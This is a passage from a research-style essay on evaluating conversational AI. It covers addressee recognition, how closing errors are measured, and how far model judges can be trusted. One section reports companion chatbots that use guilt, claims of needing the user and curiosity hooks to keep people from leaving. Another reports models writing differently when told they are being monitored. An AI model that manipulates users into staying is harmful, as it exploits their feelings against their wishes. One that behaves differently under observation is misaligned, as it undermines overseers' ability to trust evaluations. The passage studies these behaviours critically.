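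"The user is a child" describes the reader and may be false, but "Don't discuss violence" is a limit on content that can still apply when the description is wrong. The risks of wrongly setting them aside also differ. Suppose the model is 90% sure that it is talking to an adult. Simple wording does an adult a small harm, counted as 1, and harder wording does a child a harm of 2. Keeping the simple wording has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and changing it has an expected harm of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the model should change it. Now suppose the content limits also do an adult a harm of 1, but unsuitable content would do a child a harm of 20. Keeping the limits has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and lifting them has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the model should keep them.

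The numbers are invented. OpenAI's draft would still require the model to follow an explicit order to use short words, but the model can at least tell the user, "I'm set up for younger children, so my answer on pensions will be very simple." An adult can then look for a fuller answer elsewhere, and a child is no worse off for reading the message.

### Who is speaking to whom

An ordinary chat has only two parties, so the model rarely has to work out who is speaking to whom. It does have to in group chats, in meetings, around a voice assistant in a kitchen, and when a user pastes in somebody else's words. Someone might paste a sister's text, "what time are you getting here??", and add "fourth one today". The sister was asking the user, so a model that replies "I can't travel" has misread who the question was for. Under OpenAI's draft, models should treat instructions inside quoted text as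 information and not obey them, but many people paste messages without quotation marks.

*An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on three-person discussions in Japanese about questions such as which city could replace Tokyo as the capital. In 75 of the 387 turns the researchers labelled, the speaker addressed a particular person as the next to talk, and in the rest anyone could have answered. GPT-4o read a transcript of the latest turns and either named the addressee or answered that there was none.

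It was right 80.9% of the time, compared with the 80.6% that always answering "none" would have achieved. The breakdown, calculated from the benchmark's counts, is more informative.

| Method | Correct when the speaker addressed one person (75 turns) | Correct when anyone could answer (312 turns) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the transcript | 9 (12%) | 304 (97%) | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o with the transcript and gaze | 12 (16%) | 279 (89%) | 75.2% |
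| Always answering "none" | 0 (0%) | 312 (100%) | 80.6% |

GPT-4o correctly identified who was being addressed when one speaker used another's name and asked what she thought. It failed when a speaker corrected someone's guess about a district of Osaka. Inoue and colleagues point out that the speaker was looking at the person who had guessed, but the transcript also contained a strong clue, because a correction normally goes to the person who made the mistake. When they added automatic estimates of where each speaker was looking, GPT-4o named a specific addressee more often and was usually wrong.

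The labels have their own weakness, since one researcher labelled four of the five discussions alone. GPT-4o is also an old model now. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on recordings of four-person meetings in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received sound and video, identified addressees better than models given only text, but worse than people did.

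The people weren't very accurate either. They were not native English speakers, which may have lowered their accuracy, but the task is also difficult. The trained annotators who labelled the meetings could consult the whole recording and still agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of about 0.45 to 0.56. Some utterances have no clear addressee, so we shouldn't expect any model to match the labels every time. Fukuda and colleagues also found that text-only models predicted the next speaker better than people did, whereas GPT-4o had scored 46% on Inoue and colleagues' version of that task, where guessing gives 50%.

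More information about the room doesn't seem to be enough for a model to tell who is being addressed. *BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) used microphones to work out which direction a voice came from and marked the speaker on the video. On 9,498 utterances, this raised a model's accuracy at identifying the speaker from 54% to 74%, but its accuracy at identifying the addressee by only about two percentage points. With the transcript alone, the model chose the right addressee about 55% of the time, roughly the same as with unmarked video. Lobandi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difficulty to deciding whether a speaker is addressing one person or the whole group, which depends more on the words than on where people are.

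They also found that a model learns to output "group" if its training rewards the most likely answer, so they reduced the reward for common answers. Testers need a similar precaution, because a group-chat assistant that never replied would score well on overall accuracy if most messages were for other people. Averaging the two percentages in each row of the table gives 55% for GPT-4o with the transcript and 50% for the program that always answers "none", which better reflects how little the model detected.

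These studies concern spoken conversation, and written group chats often have names and reply markers that make the addressee easier to identify. Still, the studies suggest that a model's ability to write for a named reader is weak evidence that it can tell who is being addressed.

### Telling a model that someone is watching

An assistant's words may also reach people outside the chat, such as an operator reading the logs. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) tested whether telling a model about such people changes how it writes. They had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence is conscious, and ran 20 debates with each of five system prompts.

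They divided the number of different words by the total number of words and calculated how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds. They also measured average message length.

| What the system prompt told the models | Rise in word variety | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
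| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the intended audience, but nobody is monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Word variety differed significantly between only one pair of prompts, one with researchers as monitors and one with researchers as an audience that wasn't monitoring. The difference between human and AI monitors could easily be due to chance, though Covas and Hidalgo Toledo treat it as evidence that the observer's identity matters. The result for length is statistically much stronger, but the effect is small, with messages for the intended audience only about 3% longer than the rest.

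Another problem with the word-variety measure is that longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio. If messages became shorter during a debate, word variety would appear to increase even if the style stayed the same. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo give only average lengths for whole debates, so readers can't check whether this happened. Musicco and colleagues largely avoided the problem by averaging the ratio over stretches of text of fixed length.

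A repeat of the experiment produced the same averages as the original, to one decimal place, in three of the four repeated conditions. With this much variation between debates, two independent sets of 20 would typically differ by a point or two, so the repeat adds less confidence than such a close match normally would.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that the pattern fits Bell's theory of audience design, in which speakers adjust their style most for the people they address and less for more distant listeners. The models in these debates were addressing one another. Researchers who monitored them were closer to overhearers, and those described as the intended audience were closer to auditors or even addressees. Bell's ranking would predict the biggest change for the intended audience and the smallest when nobody is there. Message length partly fits this prediction, since messages were longest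 for the intended audience. But word variety contradicts it, rising least for that audience, even less than in debates that nobody observed.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo explain the order by how much each audience evaluates the speaker, but Bell doesn't use evaluation as a criterion in his ranking. His theory also concerns how speakers adapt to particular kinds of listeners. A closer test would keep the topic fixed, change the audience from, say, professors to schoolchildren, and check whether the wording changed in the expected direction.

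Covas and Hidalgo Toledo noticed that the models monitored by researchers often used numbered points and bold headings, while the unobserved models wrote more flowing prose. They didn't count these features, so this is only an impression. But a system prompt that mentions researchers or evaluation might encourage the formatting that a genre or audience test is meant to detect, and testers can easily leave such words out.

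### A blind-reader test

Seeing the user's message can influence how someone scores the reply. A scorer who knows that a child asked the question may judge any short paragraph suitable for a child. The matching task in Musicco and colleagues' study avoids this because the judges see only the text. A tester can adapt the task for ordinary chat by writing messages that share a subject but call for replies to different readers.

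| Message | Whom the reply should address |
|---|---|
| "keep waking at 4am. why does that happen" | An adult with no obvious medical training |
| "keep waking at 4am. sleep study was clear and my ferritin's fine, so what's left?" | An adult who knows the basics |
| "im 8 and i keep waking up when its still dark. why" | A child |
| "keep waking at 4am. write a text to my boss saying I'll be in late" | The boss, with any covering remark for the user |

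The blind reader sees one reply at a time, so they can't match the last one by elimination. They first answer an open question: "Who is this written to, and what do they already know?" They then choose from a list, which should include "anyone" and "can't tell". The list comes second because seeing it first would suggest audiences the reader might not have thought of. Finally, the reader marks any sentence that seems to address someone else.

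Before asking what age or level of knowledge a reply is written for, the tester should remove phrases that announce the reader, such as "Great question for an eight-year-old!", because a model could write that and then explain circadian rhythms in textbook language. Greetings in letters and text messages should stay, because they are part of the document.

A reply fails if the blind reader confidently identifies the wrong person. The answer "anyone" also counts as a failure for the reply to the eight-year-old, whose message gave a clear age, but it may be fine for the reply to the first message in the table. "Can't tell" is often fine for small talk, since a reply like "Of course there is. It's always the last one." contains almost nothing about its reader. The tester should report "anyone" and "can't tell" separately from misidentifications.

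Testers can also check the text to the boss more directly, by pasting the reply into a message exactly as the product would and looking for anything the boss shouldn't see. A short remark above a clearly separate draft passes in a chat window but fails in a product that sends or inserts the whole reply. The test set needs both settings, so that a model can't pass by always adding a remark or by never adding one.

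A blind reader could correctly identify a cheerful, sing-song paragraph as meant for a child, even if a child couldn't understand it. For a sample of replies, people from the intended audience should therefore read the text and explain it back. This takes more effort than matching labels, but even a few such readings would show whether the model had adjusted its explanation or only its tone.

To find out why a model fails, the tester can add a second version of each message with the reader identified, as with the question about the sky. If the model fails that version too, a better description of the user won't help.

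Group chats need a different procedure because the assistant sometimes shouldn't reply. The tester gives the model a conversation in which some messages are for the assistant, some for another person and some for everyone, and records how often it replies in each case. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between interrupting two people who are talking to each other and ignoring a direct question.

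## Ending too early or too late

An assistant in a group chat sometimes shouldn't reply, whereas in an ordinary chat it always does. A developer who stops it from ending exchanges too early can easily make it prolong them instead.

As a made-up example, suppose a tester has 100 remarks that invite more talk and 100 messages that wrap something up, such as "got it, thanks". The developer sees that the model often cuts the conversation short after the remarks that invite more talk, and adds "End every reply with a question" to the system prompt.

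| | Remarks cut short | Closers prolonged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 45 |
| After the instruction | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80 |

A tester who used only the remarks would report that errors had fallen by three quarters. The instruction "Keep it brief and don't ask follow-up questions" would probably reduce errors on the closers and increase them on the remarks, so it would look like a success in a test made up only of closers.

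### Answers, topics and conversations

Giving a final answer, closing a topic and ending a conversation are different things, though they often happen together. Suppose a user asks for the name of the film about a man trapped in a phone box. "*Phone Booth*, from 2002" is a final answer, because the user has nothing more to find out. The topic may still be open, since the user might add, "watched it on a plane, never been so tense". The topic closes when neither side has anything to add, and the conversation can then move to another. People also end conversations while a topic is still open ("got to run, tell me later").

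A model can answer before the user has finished explaining, close a topic the user wanted to pursue, or make it awkward for the user to leave. Researchers have measured the first and third of these errors, as well as the failure to let a topic drop. They have barely measured closing a topic too soon, although it is the error that matters most in small talk.

### Ending too early

Vibesbench criticizes models for "ticket closing", which means finding a task, resolving it and leaving nothing to explore. The direct evidence comes mostly from its transcripts and the dead ends in Ramnauth and colleagues' small-talk study, and there appears to be no published count of how often any model does this.

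The nearest measurement is of premature answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split up problems that had a known solution or an established scoring method. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and the user then adds one fact per message. If the melting rate comes last, a model that answers one message early might give three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

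GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which fact to reveal next, so that it could respond to the model's questions. The conversation stopped when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no facts left. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running each problem ten times. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole problem at once. When the models got all the reworded pieces in a single list, they did about 95% as well as on the original problems, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop.

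For two of the tasks, coding and mathematics, the researchers also grouped the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer.

| First attempt at an answer | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Middle fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when they first answered in the last fifth of a conversation than in the first fifth. But scores didn't always rise steadily. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 66.4 in the fourth fifth to 50.2 in the last.

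According to the later conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), a model that answered early could try again after each new fact and was scored on its best attempt. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model answering early fills the gaps with guesses, then relies on them even when they conflict with what the user says next.

This is plausible, but the models chose when to answer, so the problems they rushed may have been harder in other ways. The mix of tasks can't explain much of the gap, since the models averaged about 51 on the split coding problems and 60 on the split mathematics problems. The stopping rule might explain more. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if "last fifth" refers to the turns that took place, a model that gets its first answer right will normally be counted in that group however early it answered.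 This problem is largely avoided if the phrase refers to the turns available. The paper's wording allows either reading.

The breakdown leaves out the other four tasks because models usually answered those in the first turn. For table captions and document summaries, the set-up required an answer every time. For database queries and commands to other software, the models mostly answered even though the set-up didn't require it.

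In open-ended talk, this applies fairly well to a request that the user hasn't finished explaining, such as the earlier one for "something about my dad for saturday". If the model starts with a birthday toast and the user then mentions a funeral, the next draft could keep some of the toast's cheerfulness. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models score lower because they misunderstand what the user intends, rather than because they lack ability. If so, the errors have something in common with misreading the kind of conversation.

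It applies much less well to a passing remark, which has no missing facts and no correct answer. The simulated user also kept supplying facts until they ran out, whatever the model wrote, so the study couldn't detect whether a reply that sounded final would have made a person lose interest. The scores of 30.9 and 64.4 therefore don't measure how often models end a conversation about a film too early.

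Newer models still have the underlying problem. Laban's team has repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a 33% drop in accuracy, compared with 39% before. The headline gives 33% as a maximum, but the comparison suggests it is an average. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The article doesn't break down the results by the timing of the first answer, and nobody else appears to have published such a breakdown for models from 2026.

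Waiting longer to answer helps in some conversations but not others. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) proposes a correction that includes rewards for abstaining from an answer, while *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) argues that strategies against premature answers don't suit conversations in which the user corrects an earlier condition. Someone who writes "sorry, he wants 40 snowballs, not 60" may have been using the first answer without trouble and just needs a new one.

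### Carrying on after "got it"

*NC-Bench* tests whether models can let a topic drop. The model reads a short exchange ending with a user message and writes the next turn. In one example, the user has asked about Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, received a one-sentence explanation and replied, "Got it." The good continuation is "Glad to help clarify!" and the bad one explains family resemblance again. The second explanation is accurate but unnecessary, because the user has just said they understood the first.

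The benchmark covers 14 conversational patterns, and two of them concern closing. In one, the user acknowledges an answer with a phrase such as "okay", "got it" or "thank you". In the other, the user withdraws a request with "never mind" or "forget it". Each pattern has 20 examples in each of three settings: everyday conversation, questions about a supplied document, and service situations such as buying a car. A model judge labels what the reply does, and fixed rules determine which labels pass. (The next section covers the judge's reliability.)

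Across all seven models, 75.2% of replies to acknowledgements and 83.6% of replies to withdrawn requests passed. The figures below for each model are averages of its scores over the three settings.

| Model | Replies to "got it" and similar that passed | Replies to "never mind" and similar that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 90% |
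| Granite 3.3 8B | 78% | 98% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 73% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 45% |

Further answers made up 81% of the models' failures after an acknowledgement and 57% after a withdrawn request. Both results fit the idea that these models tend to treat any message as a request for information.

The overall rates are a poor guide to current assistants, though. Six of the seven models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the two Llama models produced more than half of the failures after acknowledgements and about 70% of those after withdrawn requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, failed on four of 60 acknowledgements and one of 60 withdrawn requests. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on acknowledgements is roughly 84% to 97%. Haiku is the small model in its family, and *NC-Bench* didn't test any of the largest commercial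 models.

On average, models passed 82% of the acknowledgements in everyday conversation but only 66% in service situations, where both Qwen models passed 60%. The service prompts may partly explain the gap. In one, the model has to play a used-car salesman and find out the type of car, the fuel and the price range, one detail at a time. A model that follows this too literally will ask about fuel after the customer has lost interest. An operator who writes a similar prompt for a shop's assistant could cause the same error.

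Real chats may produce more of these errors than *NC-Bench* found, because its prompts limit replies to about one sentence, which leaves little room for unwanted additions. Without that limit, a model can write "You're welcome!" and then add three paragraphs on related ideas.

A model also passes if it changes the subject, so it could respond to "got it" by asking about the user's pension. That may be acceptable if the user is staying, but it's irritating if they are about to leave. The benchmark also counts "haha" and "great" as signs that a topic may be over. They often are after a factual answer, but in small talk "haha" may mean that the user likes where the joke is going. A tester who used these rules for casual chat could penalise a model for continuing a joke that the user enjoyed.

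### "Is there anything else I can help with?"

*NC-Bench* also accepts any version of this question as a reply to "got it". That's reasonable, since the question serves there as what Schegloff and Sacks call a possible pre-closing, but the same words have a different function elsewhere.

| The user's last message | What "Is there anything else I can help with?" does |
|---|---|
| "got it, thanks" | Offers a last chance to raise something, which the user can ignore |
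| "my brother's moving to canada in june" | Dismisses the news, as if it were a request that the model had dealt with |
| "right, off to bed. night" | Gives someone who is leaving another question to answer |

In the second row, a question about the brother, such as "Is he going for work?", would invite more talk. It is specific to the user's remark, while the standard offer of help could follow anything. A scorer who only checks whether a reply ends in a question mark would treat the two as equal. A reply can also invite more talk without asking a question, as in "June! So he gets one nice summer before he finds out about the winters."

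Offers to do a specific task need more judgement. After explaining a tenant's rights over a broken boiler, a model might reasonably ask, "Want me to put that in an email to your landlord?" The offer follows from the user's problem, and the user may not have thought of it. If the user says "no, that's all I needed", a second offer to make a checklist or a timeline is harder to defend.

A useful check is whether the user would have to reply to end the exchange politely. "You're welcome, and good luck with the boiler" needs no reply, but "You're welcome! Would you like tips on preventing this next winter?" calls for one. The user can close the window after either, but some people don't like to leave a question unanswered, even when a chatbot asked it.

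### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

The clearest evidence of chatbots prolonging conversations that users want to end comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. Before each goodbye, GPT-4o wrote four casual messages as the user. The goodbyes came from a fixed list, which included "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then checked each reply for emotional manipulation.

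They found six tactics. The chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, claim that it would suffer, demand an answer, carry on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, or refuse to let the user go.

| App | Replies that used at least one tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
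| Flourish | 0% |

The 37% in the paper's abstract is the average for the top five apps. It leaves out Flourish, a wellness app that De Freitas and colleagues included as a contrast because they expected it to let users go. The abstract also calls the messages real farewells, although a model and a script generated the user's side of the conversations.

Ignoring the goodbye accounted for only about 3% of the manipulation. The apps usually detected the goodbye and tried to persuade the user to stay, whereas the small models in *NC-Bench* mostly kept answering. Better recognition of closing signals might help a model that keeps answering, but it wouldn't help an app that already detects them.

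Some of the replies may have other explanations. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to being left. The user also left abruptly after four messages, whatever the chatbot had just asked. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving early. A friend might also say "You're leaving already?", but "I exist solely for you" is much harder to excuse.

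De Freitas and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies at random, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
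| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Says they were just getting to know each other | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a stage direction | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Every tactic kept people longer than the plain goodbye, but few seem to have stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which the participant had replied at least once more, and in about three quarters the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. Ratings of enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages, but curiosity explained the ones that followed the "one more thing" reply. In a final experiment,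 the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

The participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so some may not have minded staying. This affects all six groups alike, so they can still be compared with each other. The bigger limitation is that De Freitas and colleagues studied only companions. They deliberately excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT, for which there appear to be no comparable rates. An assistant is unlikely to pretend to grab a user's arm, but it could ask "Before you go, want to see one trick most people miss?", which appeals to curiosity just as the most effective reply in the experiment did.

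The results also show why whether a model ends conversations too early should not be measured by how many more messages the user sends. By that measure, the "one more thing" reply would be the best in the table and the plain goodbye the worst. A developer who trained a model to maximise further messages could produce an assistant that people find hard to leave, and might report it as more engaging.

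Accepting a user's goodbye is not always right. If a user has talked about wanting to die and then writes "ok. goodbye", a cheerful "Take care!" could be a terrible mistake. Such messages belong in a safety test with its own rules, not in a test of closing errors.

### A paired test

A tester can test for both errors with one exchange by changing only the user's last message. In this constructed example, the user has asked how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model has answered six minutes, followed by cold water.

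| The user's last message | A reply that passes | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| "my gran timed hers by singing two hymns" | "Two hymns! I hope nobody ever picked a slow one." | "What a charming tradition! Enjoy your egg." |
| "perfect, thanks" | "Enjoy!" | "For a firmer yolk, try eight minutes. Would you like a chart of timings?" |

The failing reply to the story about the grandmother is friendly, short and addressed to the right person, so it would pass most checks for the other errors. But it ends the conversation by sending the user off to breakfast when they had started to reminisce.

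A model could do well on this pair by matching words like "thanks", so the set needs messages where such words don't show whether the user is finished. "perfect, thanks. does it matter if they're straight from the fridge?" contains "thanks" but needs an answer. "right, toast's up" contains no thanks or goodbye, but the user is clearly leaving to eat. The tester should also vary the length of the exchange before the last message, because a story about a grandmother may mean something different in the second turn than in the twentieth.

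Most of the closing messages should be thanks and acknowledgements rather than goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues searched real chatbot conversations for 60 common farewell expressions and found them in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% on Flourish. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so they fit best at the end of the long test items. The test can't include users who leave without a word, because they give the model nothing to reply to.

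To score replies to open remarks, the tester can show each exchange to a few readers and ask them to write the user's next message. If most of them can only write "yeah" or have to start a new subject, the reply has closed the topic. This is better than asking readers whether the reply "keeps the conversation going", which would favour replies with a question tacked on the end. Readers should also be able to note that they'd feel pushed to answer, because a reply with four questions is easy to continue but tiring to receive.

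When the user's message closes the conversation, the scorer can record the worst of three faults in the reply: adding a sentence of information, asking a question or making an offer, or appealing to the user's feelings. An extra sentence after "thanks" wastes a few seconds, but an appeal to guilt is far more serious, and a single failure rate would not show a shift from one to the other. The scorer can accept one polite "anything else?" after an acknowledgement but should count it as a question after a goodbye.

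The tester should run the set with the same neutral system prompt and no length limit, then repeat it with an instruction to keep each reply to about one sentence, as *NC-Bench* does. If the model prolongs far fewer exchanges under the limit, it may only have lacked the space to add anything. As with the earlier pairs, both halves have to pass. The tester should report the rates of early and late endings together, so that a correction like the invented one at the start of this section isn't mistaken for an improvement.

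## Scoring the replies: readers, model judges and error rates

An error rate depends on who decides what counts as an error. A tester can publish the conversations and let readers judge, ask people to label each reply, or have another language model label them. Many testers now use a model because it can label thousands of replies in an afternoon, but its labels need to be checked against human labels, and people don't always agree.

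### Publishing transcripts

Vibesbench publishes its transcripts with commentary and rejects model judges. A good argument for this approach is that a model judge is usually an assistant model itself. If training has taught assistants to treat a complete, structured reply as a good one, the judge may approve of a memo about Ian Malcolm for the same reason the other model wrote it. A commentator can also point to the exact sentence where a reply goes wrong, and a reader who disagrees can say why.

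Transcripts without error rates can make a good model look bad. Suppose a model answers only 3% of casual remarks with a document. Someone who tries 50 remarks still has a 78% chance of getting at least one such reply, and that transcript will look just as bad as one from a model that fails 30% of the time. A developer also can't tell from a handful of transcripts whether a change to the model helped.

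A tester can publish transcripts along with the error rate. If the transcripts are a random sample of the passes and failures behind that rate, readers can check whether they would have scored them the same way.

### What human readers agree on

People sometimes disagree about a reply because they disagree about what the user wanted. *GrowLoop* (2026), a method for evaluating conversation, includes an example in which a user is about to be late on their third day at a new job because of subway maintenance. One annotator thought the user only needed to hear that the disruption was an acceptable excuse, which would make the reply's advice a genre error. Another found the same reply logical and thorough, and thought its advice dealt with the concern well.

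Readers agree more when the question is narrow. For *MEDAL* (2025), annotators read casual conversations with chatbots in several languages and answered yes-or-no questions about particular faults. They agreed in over 89% of cases on average, with agreement over 95% for false or unsafe statements and over 74% for repetitiveness. In *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, annotators agreed well on whether an assistant had used the right honorifics. They agreed less on whether it was concise or had followed up appropriately, because they had different ideas of how brief a spoken answer should be.

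Style is even harder to score consistently. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three outside raters scored two sets of dialogues. Their agreement on style had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.07 for one set and 0.09 for the other, about what guessing would produce. Alpha was below 0.25 for everything else they rated, including which dialogues they preferred.

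A tester should ask narrow questions, such as "Does this reply give advice?" or "Could the user send this as it is?", before asking whether the reply feels right. A reply can pass all the narrow questions and still be odd. One open question at the end, with its results reported separately, would catch some of those replies.

Percentage agreement can also be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two readers each flag 10 replies out of 200, but only 2 replies are flagged by both. They disagree on 16 replies and agree on the other 184, or 92%, but 182 of those are replies that neither flagged. Two people who each flagged 5% of replies at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

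Kappa can't be calculated when two annotators give every item the same label. This happened with *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers about a user. Both annotators marked all 400 of the preferences they checked as still valid, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would agree on an invalid one. To measure how well readers recognise genre errors, a tester needs to give them a sample with many likely errors, then calculate the error rate from a separate, representative sample.

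Disagreement between readers also limits how well any automatic score can do. When Subasic and colleagues compared automatic style scores with human ones, the correlation rose as the human raters agreed more with each other, from 0.52 to 0.88 for the best measure and from 0.12 to 0.46 for the weakest. Part of that rise is expected, because an average of conflicting opinions is hard for any measure to match.

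### Two checks on model judges

Anyone who uses a model judge should show that its labels match people's on the same kind of reply. *NC-Bench*, discussed in the previous section, includes such a check. A human annotator labelled what each of 60 replies did, without seeing the labels from the judge, Mistral Large.

The judge and the annotator chose the same label for 47 of the 60 replies (kappa 0.749). They agreed on whether the reply passed for 57 of the 60 (kappa 0.899). Agreement on passing was higher because different labels can lead to the same result. If one rater calls "Great, enjoy the trip" an acknowledgement and the other calls it an assessment, the reply passes either way. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, also agreed with the annotator on whether the reply passed for 57 of the 60.

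The agreement was good, but the check was small. The 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 86% to 98%, and only 16 of the 60 replies responded to a user who was closing a topic or withdrawing a request. With only one annotator, the check shows that the judge can reproduce one person's reading, but not whether a second person would have read the replies the same way.

A check on style went much worse. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how training changes a model's response to dialect (the next section covers their training method). They took 40 pairs of model replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, written once in a dialect such as African American English and once in equally informal Standard English. A panel of at least five people with doctoral-level training discussed each pair and decided which reply was more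 formal, or whether they were about the same. Two model judges received the same instructions and options.

| | Panel | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs called about equally formal (out of 40) | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Same choice as the panel, where the panel chose a reply (out of 15) | – | 14 | 12 |
| Same answer as the panel on whether a dialect feature was present (out of 44) | – | 43 | 34 |

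Over all 40 pairs, Qwen3-8B matched the panel on 12, or 30%, and the other judge matched it on at most 17. The two judges agreed with each other far more often, on 30 pairs. If Kou and colleagues had left out the pairs that the panel called equal, one judge would have agreed with the panel 93% of the time and the other 80%, and both would have seemed reliable.

The last row of the table shows that gpt-oss-20b could read the replies well enough, since it almost always agreed with the panel on whether a reply contained a particular feature, such as "ain't". A reader can settle that question by pointing to a word, much as a judge in *NC-Bench* can settle whether a reply explains something again. Formality is a matter of degree, and any two different texts differ in it at least slightly, so anyone who calls them equal has to decide how large a difference is worth mentioning. People seem to ignore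 a single longer word or a missing contraction, whereas a model asked which of two replies is more formal may base its answer on that difference.

GPT-5 also tends to pick a winner rather than call a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes 3,662 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored as equal when it saw them one at a time, but where a reference score favoured one answer. When GPT-5 saw both answers together and could call a tie, it still picked one 97.9% of the time. It was right in 78.5% of the pairs, so direct comparison did help when there was a real difference. On the formality pairs, the same tendency would lead a judge to report differences that people don't notice.

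The judges may have detected slight differences that the panel overlooked or rightly called unimportant. The panel reached its labels by discussion, which could favour "about the same" as a compromise, and Kou and colleagues can't report how much its members agreed before the discussion. But a tester wants to know how replies come across to users, and a difference that five attentive people wouldn't mention hardly matters for that purpose.

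One easy test for this problem is to give the judge pairs that shouldn't differ, such as two replies by the same model to the same remark, and count how often it picks one. Another is to swap the order of the replies and ask again. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), where models chose the more relevant of two search results, swapping the order reversed the choice in about 24% to 45% of pairs. When the choice stayed the same after the swap, it was right at least 85% of the time. Counting every reversal as a tie would remove some of the false differences, but not those where the judge consistently reacts to the same trivial cue.

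Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label items, mostly about how one sentence relates to another, and found 51 that all nine got wrong. If nine judges each independently got 20% of items wrong, all nine would be wrong together on about one item in two million. On another dataset in the study, which tests judgements about assistants' replies, the best single judge was more accurate than any way of combining the votes. These results support the worry about assistants judging assistants, because judges with similar training can share a mistake that a majority vote won't reveal.

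### Simulated users

Many studies in earlier sections also used a model to play the user. This makes long conversations easy to produce, but it can hide closing errors in particular.

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used WildChat conversations to test how well models play the user. They gave a model the user's first message and the chatbot's reply, and asked it either to write the user's next message or to indicate that the user would have stopped. They began with nine open models, 46 prompts and 2,000 English conversations, then ran the best prompts with three of the models on 100,000 conversations. Twelve people attempted the same task on a smaller set.

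The models continued the conversation between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, although most WildChat conversations end within three turns. They stopped about as often when the real user had continued as when the real user had left. On a score that combines missed endings with false ones, all nine models did worse than stopping at random half the time, while the people did better. That random baseline is a low standard, even though stopping so often helps its score.

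A simulated user like this can hide both kinds of closing error. If the assistant writes a verdict that leaves nothing to add, the simulated user will add something anyway, and the conversation will look healthy. If the simulated user rarely tries to leave, the assistant has few chances to make the opposite error of keeping it in the conversation.

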